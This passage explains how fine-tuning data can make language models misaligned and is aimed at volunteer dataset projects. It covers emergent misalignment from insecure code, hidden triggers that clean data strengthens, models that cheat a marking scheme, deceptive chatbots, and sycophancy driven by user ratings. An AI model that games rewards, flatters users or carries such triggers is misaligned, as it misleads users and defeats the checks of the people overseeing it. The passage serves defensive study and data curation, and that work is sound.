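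Good results on general questions can also be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. But when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code, models trained with 20% insecure code did much worse: 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

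The effect was weaker with recipes. After training on a set in which a fifth of the recipes were for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry.

This may explain why repairs can look easier than they are. The OpenAI researchers almost eliminated misalignment with 35 training steps on correct answers, using four examples per step. Dubiński and colleagues also got good results on standard questions after further training, but even after 10,000 helpful examples, misaligned answers still appeared when the prompt resembled the original coding tasks. A project that finds a batch of bad contributions after training should test the model on prompts like those in the batch. Retraining without the batch is safer than adding good examples to offset it.

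Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open-source models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and reports that stopping training early usually prevented it. But Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), produced it in all four models they tried, which had only 7 to 27 billion parameters and gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Different training data or scoring may explain the conflicting results, but the second study shows that using a small model is not reliable protection. Saving copies of the model during training and testing each one is inexpensive, and lets a developer go back to an earlier copy if a later one is misaligned.

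*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that dividing a fixed amount of bad data among more domains increased broad misalignment. Bad answers concentrated on one subject may do the most damage to the model's answers on that subject, but the same number of harmful answers spread across many subjects may change its general behaviour more.

### When clean data makes the effect stronger

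Adding good examples can even bring out a behaviour that the bad examples didn't teach on their own. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed this with an experiment on bird names. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 600 requests to name a bird, all from a user called Michael and answered with obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book. The model then answered Michael's unrelated questions like a 19th-century person only 8.1% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users to the training data, answered with names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9%. The rate stayed low for other users.

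When every example has both a bird question and the name Michael, either one could explain the old-fashioned answers. The question makes up much more of the prompt, so training mostly connects the behaviour to the question. The clean examples have the same kind of question but modern answers, so only the name can explain the difference.

The researchers also describe this with a simple formula. The strength of the hidden behaviour, from 0 to 1, is

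$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of bad examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks match the bad ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists connecting the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The table uses the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500.

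| Bad examples | Clean examples | Strength of hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 matching | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 matching | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 unrelated | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 matching | 6% |

The experiments followed this general pattern. In a version where the hidden behaviour was answering in German, removing the names made the effect disappear, and Qwen needed about 500 bad examples even with 100,000 clean ones. The formula doesn't explain why very large numbers of bad examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

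The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, though it was smaller. The bad examples were answers that cheated on a marking scheme, under an instruction that invited cheating. Trained on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under the same instruction, not much above the 4.3% it gave before this training. When ordinary answers under a normal instruction replaced 80% of the examples, the rate rose to 15.7% under the cheating instruction but stayed at about 4% under the normal one.

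Clean data doesn't always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which bad preference labels did not create a general backdoor when they made up less than about 5% of the data. Their own experiments used two small language models, an image classifier, and data they designed for the purpose.

Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a suspicious batch by training a model only on that batch, because it may appear harmless until a developer mixes it with the rest of the dataset. Anything that appears only in the bad examples could act as the trigger, such as a joke one group of trolls always repeats or a tag the project adds to show where a message came from. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such tags before combining sources, but have not tested whether this works.

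### Does human-written text do the same?

Nearly all the evidence for emergent misalignment comes from bad answers that language models wrote. Human mistakes seem to have a different effect. The OpenAI researchers also trained GPT-4o on real insecure code from public projects, people's wrong answers to maths questions, and unsuitable questions and answers on other subjects. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but these models were also rather incoherent, and good human-written data caused almost as much trouble. Among models that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned.

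Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that strongly activated a model's internal features associated with misbehaviour, and found stories about villains, domination and manipulation. They turned these pages into answers with matching prompts and fine-tuned a model on a thousand at a time. At worst, 4.6% of the model's answers were misaligned and 32% were incoherent. When they trained on new questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same pages, the misaligned share reached 10.4%, with about 10% incoherent. As far as the researchers know, nobody has yet produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written data.

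This is somewhat reassuring for a project like OpenAssistant, where people wrote most of the answers. It is less reassuring for shared chat logs, where a model wrote the replies and some users persuaded it to misbehave, or for answers that volunteers pasted from a chatbot. Neither study tested a dataset written by deliberate trolls, and the OpenAI researchers do not rule out that more clearly malicious human text could have an effect. The bird-name experiment also shows that answers copied from an old book can change a model's general manner, though the 19th-century manner in that case was harmless.

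Hu and colleagues simulated a public chatbot whose users rate its answers. Language models played the users, some of whom had harmful or biased aims, and the chatbot trained on the 10,000 conversations that users rated highest. Its deception rate was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% with 10%, 28.8% with 20% and 36.5% when all users were biased. The overall rise is plausible, but the difference at 10% is too small to rely on. The researchers say studies with real users are still needed.

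Conversations from BlenderBot 3's public deployment made a chatbot worse when its developers trained on all the human messages, and better when they selected the replies carefully. Backdoors and emergent misalignment have been shown in the laboratory, but not yet with volunteer data. They justify looking for repeated or coordinated contributions, but a project with little time should first make sure that its ordinary answers are correct and relevant.

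### Sincere feedback that misleads

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, shows that a model can become sycophantic without trolls. Users who sincerely prefer answers that agree with them vote consistently, so collecting more votes makes that preference clearer, whereas randomly flipped votes tend to average out.

The tests before release also relied partly on what users liked. According to OpenAI, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began a full rollback on Monday.

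OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Other changes in the update, including to how the model used memory and recent data, may also have contributed to the sycophancy, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score closely tracked changes in the real rate of hearts, with a correlation of 0.95.

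The researchers then trained assistants with different weights on this score, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In live tests, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 by 28%. The paper's summary says the assistants maintained helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in its detailed results. Helpfulness fell further at the higher weight, while safety fell by a similar amount at both weights.

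Optimising for hearts could also make the assistant end its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". People often used a heart to close a conversation warmly, so the model learned to write warm goodbyes, which didn't necessarily make its answers better. The reward model also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request.

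Han and colleagues tried filtering out the examples that rewarded unsafe answers, but this barely reduced the bias. So they kept the adversarial examples and relied on a separate safety reward. That makes sense when the bias comes from what most users like.

A volunteer project that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings needs a separate test with questions where the right answer is unwelcome. The project could ask the assistant to check a proud beginner's faulty code or comment on a bad business plan, and have careful people judge whether the reply points out the problem. If the assistant does worse on these questions as its thumbs-up rate rises, the project should give the ratings less weight.
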